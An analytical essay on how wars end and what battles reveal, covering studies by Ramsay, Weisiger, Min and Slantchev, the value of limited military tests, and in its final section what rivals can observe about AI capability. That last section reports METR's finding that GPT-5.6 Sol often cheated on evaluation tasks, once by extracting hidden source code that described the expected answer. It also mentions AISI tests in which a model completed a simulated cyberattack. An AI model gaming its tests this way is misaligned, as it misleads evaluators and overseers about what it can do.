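### Does more fighting bring peace closer?

In *Settling It on the Field*, Ramsay (2008) studied individual battles, whereas earlier tests had used whole wars or years of war. He took 379 battles from a US Army data set, covering 15 wars between 1904 and 1982. Countries in a coalition can stop fighting at different times, so he divided the wars into 35 pairs of opponents. For each battle, he recorded whether it was the last between that pair, and about 9 percent were. He used the number of days the two sides had spent in battle to measure how much they could have learned.

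Ramsay compared two possible patterns. If battles gradually reveal who would win a long war, the chance of peace should rise as battle days accumulate. If war instead exposes sides that were bluffing about their resolve, the chance should rise at first and then fall, because the bluffers soon give up and the remaining opponents would fight even with full information. He used spline regression, which estimates the shape of the curve from the data.

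A war's chance of ending rose over the first 30 or 40 battle days, then fell for a long stretch. After 250 to 300 days, a war was less likely to end than after its first battle. The chance rose steeply again only in the longest wars, where Ramsay thinks one side was probably exhausted. He concludes that this pattern fits the bluffing explanation and casts doubt on the idea that wars end as the two sides' beliefs about long-run success gradually converge.

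But a falling curve could also appear if learning made peace more likely in every war. Suppose half of all wars have a 50 percent chance of ending in any month. The other half start with a 5 percent chance, which rises to 10 percent by the seventh month as the two sides learn. In the first month, 27.5 percent of all wars end. By the seventh month, nearly all the easily settled wars are over, and only about 11 percent of the remaining wars end that month.

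Ramsay partly addressed this problem by allowing for fixed differences between wars and between decades. The curve kept its shape, but the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.114). Even if the shape is right, it could come from uncertainty about an opponent's capability rather than its resolve. In Slantchev's model, uncertainty about capability also leads weak opponents to settle first and strong ones last.

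The data have other weaknesses. They cover mostly Western powers and Israel and leave out naval battles, including Tsushima, where Japan destroyed a Russian fleet in 1905. Ramsay treats the last recorded battle between two sides as the end of their war, so in his data Britain's war with Japan ends in Malaya in 1941. He reports that recoding doubtful cases like this made no difference. A day of battle is also a crude measure of information, since a day of stalemate counts as much as a day on which an army collapses.

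### Victories, defeats and surprises

Another of Ramsay's results supports the learning models. Each additional victory, net of defeats, for the side that started the war lowered the chance that a given battle was the last by about one percentage point. This fits Slantchev's prediction about early victories and defeats, if the side that started the war is the one unsure of its opponent's strength. But the evidence is fragile. The effect was far from statistically significant when Ramsay left battle days out of the analysis, and it lost significance when he allowed for differences between wars and decades.

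Ramsay measured surprise by comparing each side's rate of loss in the latest battle with its rate in the war so far. For the first battle, he compared it with the rate the two countries' material resources would suggest. The most surprising battles raised the chance of peace from about 8 percent to 25 percent, but the effect was not statistically significant in his main analysis. He points out that luck affects any battle, so one odd result should not outweigh a lot of earlier evidence. That argument applies less to the first weeks of a war, when there is hardly any earlier evidence. Ramsay's analysis estimates a single effect for surprises throughout a war, so it does not test whether early ones matter more.

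Weisiger's *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016) used more evidence and reached a conclusion more favourable to the learning models. He estimated when each country suffered its battle deaths in all the interstate wars listed by the Correlates of War project, a standard catalogue of conflicts. He argues that a settlement is more likely after more extensive fighting, and that countries are more likely to make concessions when their results on the battlefield have worsened. Short bursts of intense fighting do not have the same effect. His earlier book, *Logics of War* (2013), likewise holds that when leaders expect an easy victory, events usually correct them quickly.

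Weisiger and Ramsay disagree about whether more fighting makes peace more likely. Weisiger's evidence covers many more wars, while Ramsay's includes details of individual battles. They also measure fighting differently, which matters because two armies can spend months in battle with few deaths or suffer enormous losses in a week. Neither measure shows how far the results differed from what the leaders expected.

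Weisiger also finds that replacing a leader can be part of how a country learns, especially in autocracies. Successors with no political connection to the leader who entered the war tend to take over when it is going badly, and they are more likely to end it. A government can therefore act on bad news even if its original leader never does. But new leaders may also find it easier to make peace because nobody blames them for starting the war, whether or not they judge the enemy's strength more accurately.

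### Recent battles and peace talks

In *Words of War*, Eric Min (2025) collected daily data on negotiations as well as battles in 92 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. On any day, a war in his analysis is in one of three states: fighting without talks, fighting with talks, or over. He estimated how battlefield results affect the rate at which wars move between these states. His main measure of those results, recent imbalance, is how far the battles of the previous 60 days favoured one side.

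Min analysed wars before and after 1945 separately because he argues that the international institutions created after the Second World War put more pressure on enemies to talk. The table shows the effect of a one-unit increase in recent imbalance, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses. A one-unit increase is a little more than the typical variation within a war.

| Change in the war | Wars before 1945 | Wars after 1945 |
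|---|---|---|
| Talks begin | Rate rises 15 percent (7 to 24) | Rate rises 9 percent (−12 to 35) |
| Talks end in a settlement | Rate rises 27 percent (11 to 45) | Rate rises 122 percent (18 to 316) |

Before 1945, a clear trend on the battlefield made talks more likely to start and more likely to succeed. After 1945, events on the battlefield had little bearing on whether talks began, but talks still succeeded more often when one side was clearly winning. The size of this post-1945 effect on success is very uncertain, as the wide interval shows.

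Min illustrates the difference with two wars. In 1897, Greece and Turkey did not negotiate until the fighting had clearly shown Turkish superiority. In the 1974 war over Cyprus, outside pressure produced constant talks, but they achieved little until Turkey had made large territorial gains.

Talks between enemies are therefore weak evidence that their beliefs have converged, particularly in recent wars. Enemies negotiated on 11 percent of the days of war before 1945 and on 28 percent afterwards. Third parties brought about 23 percent of the earlier talks and 67 percent of the later ones. Over the whole period, compared with a day without talks, a war was about 12 times as likely to end the next day if the two sides were holding talks they had arranged themselves, but only about three times as likely if outsiders had arranged them.

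Min found that the overall record of battles since the start of the war had almost no effect on negotiations. The simplest learning models have trouble explaining this, because if each side's strength stays the same, Bayes' rule gives an old battle as much weight as a recent one. Leaders might reasonably favour recent battles because strength changes during a war, or they might just forget the older ones. Learning may also have little effect on settlement, and a losing side may settle because it has lost ground or fears losing more. Min's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

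### When talks change the fighting

Min also found that talks can affect later battles. He compared the 60 days before and after 143 rounds of negotiation that failed to end a war. After the talks, the fighting usually shifted in favour of the side that had been attacked. The share of battles each side had won also moved slightly closer to its share of the two sides' combined material resources, measured by population, industry and armed forces. The shift was greatest after the first failed talks. When Min placed imaginary talks at random dates in the data, he found no such shift.

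His explanation is that an attacker starts with an advantage because it chooses the time and place, and a pause gives the defender time to mobilise. Early battles may therefore reveal more about how well the attacker prepared its first strike than about how a long war would go. If a strong defender and a weak one would each lose the first battle to a surprise attack nine times in ten, the attacker's victory would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a careful attacker would learn nothing from it about the defender's strength.

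If a side can use talks to rearm, agreeing to talk is also weaker evidence that it is ready to settle. Min found 30 percent fewer battles per day during negotiations. There were 43 percent fewer when the enemies had arranged the talks themselves, but only 6 percent fewer when outsiders had. He thinks negotiators want less fighting whether they sincerely hope to end the war or are using the talks to prepare for more of it.

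When wars ended, the share of battles won by the side that started the war still differed from its share of material resources by an average of 0.318, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a country with half the resources might have won four fifths of the battles. Min notes that material resources may be a poor guide to what happens in war. The gap also shows that they are hard to use as a substitute for leaders' beliefs. If leaders began with expectations based on resources, either the fighting must have changed their minds a great deal or they settled without agreeing about their relative strength. If they never held such expectations, the gap does not measure how much they learned.

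### Battlefield news without secrets about strength

A war can also follow the pattern of a learning model when both sides know exactly how strong they are. Ramos-Mercado's *Reasons for Peace* models a war in which each side knows how much damage the other can do and how likely it is to win outright. But neither knows whether the other is obstinate, meaning that it will never compromise, perhaps because it wants revenge. Obstinate leaders are rare, but an ordinary leader can gain by pretending to be one.

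The weaker side may give in at the start. If it doesn't, each side waits for the other to concede, and each becomes more convinced that its opponent is obstinate. Let μ be the initial belief that a side is obstinate. Let S and W be the losses that the stronger and weaker sides would expect from fighting on with no further chance to negotiate. In the simplest case, in which the two sides negotiate during a ceasefire, the chance that the weaker side does not give in at the start is

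q = μ^(1 − S/W).

If μ is 0.01 and the weaker side would lose twice as much as the stronger one, q is 0.1, so the weaker side gives in immediately nine times in ten. If it refuses, the stronger side raises its estimate of the chance that the weaker side is obstinate from 1 percent to 10 percent. From then on, the stronger side concedes at twice the rate of the weaker one, because the weaker side loses more by waiting and will hold out only if the stronger side is more likely to give in.

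In the model, both sides know their relative strength from the start. Battlefield news is a rare event that destroys part of what they are fighting over. One side may concede as soon as this happens. Otherwise, they go back to waiting, but concede at a faster rate than before. An outside observer who saw a settlement follow such an event might wrongly conclude that one side had learned it was weaker than it thought.

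Ramos-Mercado argues that his assumption fits real wars better than hidden capability does. He estimates that in about a quarter of wars, one side had at least ten times the other's military capacity, and it is hard to believe that Argentina did not know it was weaker than Britain in 1982. But a side can know it is weaker and still be unsure how much weaker, or how long it could hold out. Slantchev's model already explains why such a side might fight, since a short war can improve its terms even if it would lose a long one.

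Tests of the model on an expanded version of Min's data suggest that pauses in fighting lead to more fighting later, as the model predicts. To estimate cause and effect, Ramos-Mercado uses changes in population, energy production and steel output, which he assumes affect the length of a war only through talks and pauses. This is a strong assumption because the same changes could affect how long a country can keep fighting. His estimates are also orders of magnitude larger than the simple correlations, which is another reason for caution.

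The descriptive figures are also inconsistent. In one passage the share of very unequal wars falls from 35 to 23 percent after 1914, and in another it rises from 18 to 29 percent. More importantly for the learning models, the tests cover talks, pauses and the balance of resources, but not the arrival of battlefield news or whether leaders thought their opponents were obstinate.

### Inferring beliefs from the settlement

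All of these studies face the problem that a settlement can itself look like evidence that beliefs converged. Chan (2003), in *Explaining War Termination*, writes that wars end when the two sides "reach convergent expectations that they have more to gain or less to lose" by stopping. This is close to true by definition for any war that ends by agreement, since each side presumably thought stopping was better than fighting on. But both sides could think that and still disagree about who was stronger.

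Suppose each side believes it has a 65 percent chance of winning, so their estimates add up to 1.3. If fighting on would cost each side 0.1, they can settle only if the estimates add up to no more than 1.2. If ammunition then runs short and the cost rises to 0.2 for each side, that limit rises to 1.4, and the two can settle even though neither has changed its estimate.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat any outcome as support for the learning models, by saying that beliefs have not yet converged while a war continues and that they have once it ends. Testing the models requires evidence about beliefs that does not depend on whether the war ended, such as leaders' private estimates of their chances, written down before and after important battles. Public demands are weaker evidence, since a leader may exaggerate them to get better terms.

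### War aims that did not follow the fighting

Historians can sometimes find such private estimates in cabinet minutes, letters and diaries. Hein Goemans used such records in *War and Punishment* (2000), his book about the First World War. He argued that leaders' responses to bad news depend on what will happen to them if they lose. A democratic leader who loses a war may lose office, but usually nothing worse. A dictator with firm control can often survive a modest defeat. Leaders of regimes between these two may face exile, prison or death even after a modest defeat, so they have little to lose by risking a complete one.

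Goemans placed imperial Germany in this middle group. He argued that as its leaders became less confident of winning, they did not lower their war aims, because only large gains would satisfy the public and protect the regime. Instead, they turned to gambles such as unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917. If this is right, German leaders learned from the fighting, but learning made a settlement harder to reach.

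Dan Reiter's *How Wars End* (2009) stresses a commitment problem. A side that doubts its enemy will keep a peace agreement may refuse to lower its demands after a defeat. Britain in 1940 is one of his cases. As France fell, Britain's prospects looked much worse, and the war cabinet discussed whether to explore terms through Italy. It decided to fight on, partly because ministers doubted that any terms from Hitler would leave Britain secure.

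The Korean War fits the learning models better, at least in its first year. The United States first fought to restore South Korea. After the successful landing at Inchon in September 1950, it tried to unite Korea by force. It gave up that aim after China intervened and drove American troops back. By the summer of 1951, the front was fairly stable, armistice talks had begun, and neither side had much left to learn about who would win the next battle. Yet the war went on for two more years, largely because the two sides disagreed over whether to return prisoners who did not want to go home.

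### The war in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is hard for the learning models to explain because the first weeks were so informative. Russian forces failed to take Kyiv and had withdrawn from the area by early April. Many outside experts had expected a quick Russian victory, but by then few still did. If surprises matter most early in a war, this one should have brought the two sides closer to a settlement. They negotiated that spring in Belarus and Turkey, but the talks failed and the war was still going on three years later.

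Ukraine's demands broadly followed the course of the fighting. In March 2022, its negotiators offered neutrality and proposed to leave the status of Crimea for later talks. By November, after recapturing large areas around Kharkiv and Kherson, the government was demanding that Russia withdraw from all Ukrainian territory. In March 2025, after a failed counteroffensive and a long, slow Russian advance, it accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire that did not require a Russian withdrawal first. But the United States had suspended military aid a few days earlier, so the change may reflect American pressure more than a new estimate of Russian strength.

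Russia's demands did not follow the fighting in the same way. After its defeat near Kharkiv in September 2022, Russia mobilised reservists and declared four Ukrainian regions its own territory, including land its army did not hold. In June 2024, President Putin made Ukraine's withdrawal from the parts of those regions it still held a condition for talks.

Several explanations fit these events. The defeat at Kharkiv showed that the army Russia had in the field was weak, but Russian leaders could expect a larger army to do better. Foreign weapons changed what Ukraine could do, and future supplies depended on elections and budgets in other countries. For both reasons, a battle in 2022 was poor evidence about how one in 2024 would go. Ukraine also had reason to doubt that Russia would keep a settlement, since Russia had promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and then seized Crimea in 2014.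 And Putin, like the German leaders in Goemans's account, may have feared the consequences of admitting failure.

Each of these explanations implies a different belief among Russia's leaders after Kharkiv. If they expected mobilisation to reverse the defeat, the two sides still disagreed about their future strength, and the learning models may apply. If they privately expected to do no better and raised their demands anyway, the models do not apply. Their public demands don't show which they believed, because the demands are the same in both cases, and their private estimates remain secret.

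## When is a limited test of strength worth its cost, and to whom?

A government that cannot see its rival's private estimates might try to measure the rival's strength more directly, with a border skirmish, a raid or another hostile act short of full war. The two-type example from the first section shows how to calculate the value of such a limited test.

### What better information is worth

If the uninformed side in that example thinks its opponent is equally likely to be weak or strong, it offers 0.3, which only a weak opponent accepts, and expects to get 0.40 on average.

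With a perfect test, the uninformed side would offer 0.7 to a strong opponent and 0.3 to a weak one, and would keep 0.50 on average. The test is therefore worth 0.10 of the prize.

Now suppose the test gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time. If the result is "strong", the uninformed side's belief that its opponent is strong rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The safe offer is better when this belief is above two thirds, so the uninformed side offers 0.7 and keeps 0.3. If the result is "weak", the belief falls to 0.2 and the low offer is worth 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.58. The two results are equally likely, so the average is 0.44 and the test is worth 0.04.

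More generally, a test that is right with probability r brings the average to 0.2 + 0.3r, provided r is above two thirds. A less accurate test is worth nothing, because even a result of "strong" would leave the belief below two thirds, and the uninformed side would make the low offer whatever the result. Two such tests can be worth something together if their errors are independent. If each is right 60 percent of the time, two results of "strong" raise the belief to 0.69, just enough to change the offer, but the pair is worth only 0.004.

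A side that is already fairly sure of the answer also gains little from a rough test. The 80 percent test can change the offer only if the starting belief is between one third and eight ninths.

### Who gains and who loses

The table shows how the test affects both sides, at even odds and when the uninformed side already thinks its opponent is probably strong.

| Starting belief that the opponent is strong | Test | Average for the uninformed side | Average for a weak opponent | Chance of war |
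|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 50 percent |
| 0.5 | Right 80 percent of the time | 0.44 | 0.38 | 10 percent |
| 0.5 | Perfect | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.8 | None | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Right 80 percent of the time | 0.33 | 0.38 | 16 percent |
| 0.8 | Perfect | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0 |

At even odds, a test is worthwhile because it prevents wars. Without one, war breaks out half the time and the two sides lose a combined 0.2 in each war, so the average loss is 0.10. A perfect test saves that 0.10, all of which goes to the uninformed side. A weak opponent has no reason to object, since it would have received only 0.3 anyway, and it sometimes gains because an imperfect test can wrongly identify it as strong.

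When the starting belief is 0.8, the uninformed side would offer 0.7 without a test, and there would be no war. A weak opponent receives 0.7 because its rival overestimates it, and a perfect test cuts this to 0.3. The uninformed side's whole gain now comes from the weak opponent's loss. The imperfect test can also cause a war that would not otherwise happen, because a strong opponent that happens to look weak receives the low offer, refuses it and fights.

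Weak states with a reputation for strength therefore have the most reason to resist a test. In this example, resisting need not reveal their weakness, because a strong opponent would also refuse a test that involved any loss. The strong opponent gets 0.7 in every row of the table, whether by agreement or by fighting. It would want a test only if proof of its strength could get it more than its minimum, as in Slantchev's model when the strong side makes the demands.

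### The risk of escalation

A limited clash may grow into the full war that the uninformed side hoped to avoid. At even odds, that war is worth 0.30 to the uninformed side on average. If the 80 percent test leads to full war with probability e, it is worth running only if

0.44(1 − e) + 0.30e > 0.40,

which means that e must be below about 29 percent.

The limit is this high only because war costs little in the example. If a war growing out of the test cost the uninformed side 1.0, as much as the entire prize, that war would be worth −0.60 to it on average, and the limit would fall to about 4 percent. This calculation keeps the cost of a war that follows a refused offer at 0.1. If every war cost the uninformed side 1.0, it would make the safe offer when it had no test, and the limit would be about 5 percent. Even a perfect test would justify at most a 9 percent risk of escalation to a war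 that costs 1.0, compared with 50 percent when that war costs 0.1.

A government can seldom estimate this risk to within a few percentage points, partly because it does not fully control its own forces. Baliga and Sjöström cite two wars that grew out of limited moves on a frontier. In the 1750s, France and Britain sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio Valley to support their claims. Local commanders acted in ways that neither government had foreseen, their forces clashed, and neither government felt able to back down. Chinese and Indian troops pushed into border regions that the two countries had never jointly mapped, and the resulting incidents led to war in 1962.

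### Direct losses, exposed methods and adaptation

Even without escalation, a test uses up troops, equipment and money. At even odds, these losses must be below 0.04 for the 80 percent test to be worthwhile. If they are 0.02, the highest acceptable risk of escalation falls from 29 to 14 percent.

A test also shows the opponent how the tester fights. If the opponent learns enough to raise its chance of winning a later war by five percentage points, both types of opponent will insist on 0.05 more in negotiations. The uninformed side's average after the 80 percent test then drops from 0.44 to 0.39, so it would have done better to make its offer without testing.

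The opponent may also repair the weakness that the test exposed. Suppose the test is perfect, but a weak opponent then has a one in three chance of becoming strong before the two sides bargain, without the uninformed side noticing. The low offer now fails in a third of the cases where the result was "weak". The uninformed side's average falls back to 0.40, which is what it could have expected with no test and no repair. An accurate test may therefore be worth little if it takes place long before the negotiations or gives the opponent a clear list of faults to correct.

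Sometimes the uninformed side can learn without a clash, from what its opponent chooses to show. The opponent must then weigh the same problem of exposure. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long study clandestine capabilities, which work only while the enemy is unaware of a vulnerability. Austin Long explains in a 2021 International Security podcast interview, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, that ordinary weapons lose some of their value when the enemy knows about them, but a clandestine capability can lose all of it. His example is a software flaw, which the enemy can patch.

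Long says that whether a state can safely reveal such a capability depends on whether it has other ways of doing the same job and how long the enemy would need to fix the vulnerability. A state can reveal one of several methods if the fix would take years, but it will closely guard its only method if the fix is easy.

Both cases occurred in the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s, tracking them gave the United States warning of Soviet preparations for a major war that few other sources could match, and it believed that Soviet engineers could soon make the submarines harder to find. It kept the capability secret until John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed it to the Soviet Union. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines closer to home, where they could protect them. The United States eventually regained some of its ability to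 find them. By the 1980s, it was confident that Soviet shipyards would have great trouble building quieter submarines, and its admirals discussed the capability openly in Congress. One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to convince the Soviets that the challenge was too great to overcome.

Long thinks such disclosures are most useful in peacetime competition. In a major war, a state will simply use the capability. In a crisis, a disclosure may make the enemy back down, but the enemy can then fix the vulnerability and return to the dispute two years later.

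A state can sometimes reveal part of a capability and keep the rest secret. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a state can show that it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the missile's technical details. He adds that a weapon kept completely secret may work badly in war because its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions. But observers can misread a display. Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships stored better missiles out of sight below.

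### Why states keep each other guessing

In the example, the opponent's strength is fixed and a test can uncover it, but states choose how much to arm. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, study two states that start with no secrets, invest in their militaries, and then bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about how much it has invested, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war. They use this to explain why states spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about the balance of power.

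Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, explain why two states that cannot see each other's arms purchases end up choosing unpredictably between higher and lower levels of arms. If both were expected to choose levels that guaranteed peace, one of them could buy nothing, save the money and still enjoy the peace. Its rival would realize this, so the expectation could not last.

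Letting each state see the other's weapons does not necessarily solve the problem. In Jackson and Morelli's own model, two countries choose their arms at the same time, see each other's choices, then decide whether to attack. If they always matched each other and stayed at peace, either could arm slightly less without becoming worth attacking. When the losses from war are neither very small nor very large, the countries again choose their arms unpredictably, and war breaks out whenever a heavily armed country faces one armed too lightly. The basic model leaves out negotiation, which would prevent some of these wars. Still, it shows that a reliable test of a rival's current weapons gives no assurance about what the rival will build next.

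### Feigning weakness

A strong side has its own reason to avoid showing its strength. In Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010), an informed side makes a demand, and an opponent that refuses it can mobilise extra forces before the war. The informed side therefore wants to look strong while it bargains and weak if the bargaining fails.

Some invented numbers show how it handles this conflict. If the informed side is strong, it wins with probability 0.8 when the opponent does not mobilise and 0.6 when the opponent does. If it is weak, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.35. The effort of mobilising lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.1, so mobilising is worthwhile only against a strong side, which would otherwise gain 0.2 from surprise, while a weak side would gain only 0.05. The opponent mobilises if it thinks the chance that the informed side is strong is more than one in three.

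If that belief starts at one half and fighting costs each side 0.02, Slantchev's formula implies that the strong type makes the same modest demand as the weak type half the time. After a modest demand, the opponent's belief falls to exactly one third, so an opponent that refuses the demand goes to war without mobilising. The strong type accepts worse terms in negotiations for the chance to surprise its opponent in war.

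Larger gains from surprise make feints less common. If surprise raised the strong type's chance of winning to 0.9 instead of 0.8, it would feign weakness only a quarter of the time. The opponent would lose more if caught unprepared, so it mobilises on weaker suspicion, and the strong type has to ask for less to seem harmless.

The same motive makes a poor performance in a limited test ambiguous, because a strong side can fight badly on purpose or keep its best units out of the battle. Suppose the test in the two-type example is otherwise perfect, but a strong opponent holds back half the time. At even odds, the test is then worth 0.05 instead of 0.10. A "strong" result is still conclusive, but after a "weak" result there is still a one in three chance that the opponent is strong.

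### What each side learned in Korea in 1950

Slantchev's main case is China's entry into the Korean War. In late September 1950, the American government had to decide whether to send its forces into North Korea. It judged that China was very unlikely to intervene, partly because China had not readied Beijing for air raids, mobilised its economy or sent large numbers of troops across the Yalu River into Korea.

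Chinese troops then crossed the river in secret. In late October and early November they attacked the advancing UN forces, badly damaged an American regiment at Unsan and withdrew into the mountains. The clash served as a limited test for both sides, though China did not stage it simply to test American strength.

The Americans learned that Chinese soldiers were in Korea and could fight, but not how many there were. The Chinese withdrawal was poor evidence of their numbers, because a small force that had done all it could would have withdrawn, and so would a large one preparing a bigger attack. In late November the American command still estimated at most about 70,000 Chinese troops in Korea, facing more than 440,000 on the UN side. There were actually over 300,000. They had marched along mountain roads and hidden during the day, and Slantchev cites an official American history according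 to which officers could shoot any man who broke the rules on concealment. General MacArthur began an offensive on 24 November to finish the war by Christmas, and a Chinese counterattack defeated it.

Chinese commanders got more useful information from the same clash. A Chinese army report on Unsan rated American artillery, tanks and aircraft highly but judged that American infantry fought poorly at night and when cut off from support. They could use these lessons within weeks, while the size of their own force remained hidden.

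China's secrecy made the November attack so effective, but it also removed any chance of deterring the American advance. Thomas Schelling was puzzled by this because an open and early entry in force might have persuaded the UN command to stop. Slantchev answers that visible troops would have been exposed to American air power, and that the United States might have sent more forces. His explanation assumes that China would rather have deterred the advance than fought, which some historians dispute.

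### Tests that only one side sees

States also test themselves through secret exercises, weapons trials and proxy wars. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) studies a state that can run a costly test of its own strength before it receives an offer. The side making the offer can't see whether the state ran the test or what the result was. According to the paper, Russia held its 1999 Zapad exercises partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be.

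In this model, war is most likely when the test has an intermediate cost. In one illustration, war costs each side about 0.19, and the state's chance of winning could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. By the model's formulas, if the test costs less than about 0.016, the state always runs it and war follows 25 percent of the time. As the test's cost rises towards 0.0625, the risk of war rises to 40 percent. Above 0.0625, the state never runs the test and war never occurs.

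The risk rises because the two sides adjust to each other. When the test costs more, the state runs it less often. The other side is then less worried about facing an opponent that knows it is strong, so it makes a less generous offer. A state that has discovered that it is strong is more likely to refuse that offer, and this greater chance of refusal outweighs the effect of fewer tests.

Evidence that everybody can see may have the opposite effect. Gibilisco and colleagues cite research by Tchaouchev on the spread of gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century. At first, uncertainty about how well cannons worked led to more conflict, but later battlefield demonstrations reduced conflict by bringing rulers' beliefs closer together.

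### When neither side wants to find out

Two sides may also avoid a test because each fears the result. Bowen, Hwang and Krasa (2020), in *Agenda-Setter Power Dynamics*, model a leader, such as the head of a university department, who negotiates with a second party over one issue after another. At the start, neither knows whether the leader has the power to get her way against opposition. If the other party rejects her proposal, she can try to force it through, which eventually works if she is powerful and never works if she isn't. If a powerful leader would take a year on average to succeed, a year of failure lowers the probability that she is powerful from an initial 0.50 to 0.27.

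The leader and the other party compromise only when she seems moderately powerful. If she seems very powerful, she prefers to try for everything. If she seems very weak, the other party refuses to compromise, and she keeps trying for everything because she has nothing to lose. In between, she might lose the compromises she can now obtain if she tries and fails, and the other party thinks she is likely enough to succeed that it would rather compromise than provoke her.

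Issues that allow no compromise would normally force a test, but in one equilibrium the leader gives way on them, because a failed attempt would make the other party less willing to compromise on everything else. Such issues can even make compromise on the others more likely, since the other party also wants to preserve an arrangement in which the leader sometimes gives way.

Bowen and colleagues write about institutions, and their two parties start out equally ignorant, unlike a state that knows its own strength. The closest military parallel is a new, untried capability whose owner is also unsure how well it would work. The owner could lose concessions if it failed in a clash, and the rival could lose more if it succeeded, so both might prefer to leave it untested.

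## What about a rival's AI capability is hidden, and what shows without fighting?

How much a state can learn about its rival just by watching, before it risks a limited test, depends on what the rival can hide. To gain a military advantage from AI, the rival needs a capable model, enough computing power to run it, forces and commanders who can use it, and a system that keeps working once the enemy adapts. It can hide each of these separately, and some are much easier to hide than others.

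### What outsiders can see

Once a developer releases a model, foreign governments can test it too. If the developer also publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, a rival can run the model on its own machines. But these tests show only the minimum the developer can do, because it may have better unreleased models. Versions of a model with the same name can also differ in capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on two simulated company networks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the first model to complete an attack on the harder network was a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic. AISI had already tested an earlier version, which had not completed the attack.

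Computing power is harder to hide. A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can photograph it. The chip trade provides further evidence. In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy with a licence, while it tried to develop its own. He said China was "probably many years behind". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the US government had just moved to restrict chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Satellite images of China would not show this rented capacity. They also can't show whether a data centre is training a new model, serving customers or working for the army.

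Outsiders know less about how well a rival has built AI into its forces. Official statements describe policy more than performance. Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the Chinese state news agency's version, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Neither account shows how many units use AI or whether it makes them more effective.

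Reliability against an adapting enemy is the hardest part of a rival's AI capability to observe, and even the rival's own commanders may not know how reliable their systems would be. Neither AISI's tests nor *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) included an opponent trying to mislead the model. AISI's simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. The 2026 paper tested how language models reasoned about the early stages of a 2026 Middle East conflict, using only the information available at each moment. The models were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous situations involving many actors.

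Knowing one part of a rival's capability may be useless while another stays hidden. In the two-type example, suppose the rival is strong only if it has both a good model and forces that can use it. The uninformed side sees a 70 percent chance of a good model and, independently, a 50 percent chance of capable forces, so a 35 percent chance that the rival is strong. Learning that the model is good would raise this to 50 percent, still below the two thirds at which it would make a better offer, so perfect information about the model alone is worth nothing. Perfect information about the forces alone is worth 0.01 of the prize, and perfect information about both is worth 0.07.

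### One model, several scores

Even when outsiders can test a model, the score depends heavily on how they test it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for all developers and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The table shows some results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

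| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model performs with its developer's tools. To judge what a rival could do in a war, a state needs to know how the rival's model performs with the best available tools, but the rival can keep those tools secret. Such tools can make a large difference. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

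Many news reports also compared scores from different harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9 percent against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent. Astra was still far ahead, but by much less than the reports suggested.

Testers may also disagree about what counts as success. METR (2026), a research non-profit, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete half the time. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

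| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the first, which follows METR's usual method, puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. But OpenAI supplied those scores, so a foreign government might not trust them.

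How to treat cheating depends on what the tester wants to know. A company that wants reliable software should count it as failure. A state worried about attacks on its networks might be more interested in the cheating, since attackers also look for and exploit flaws in a system.

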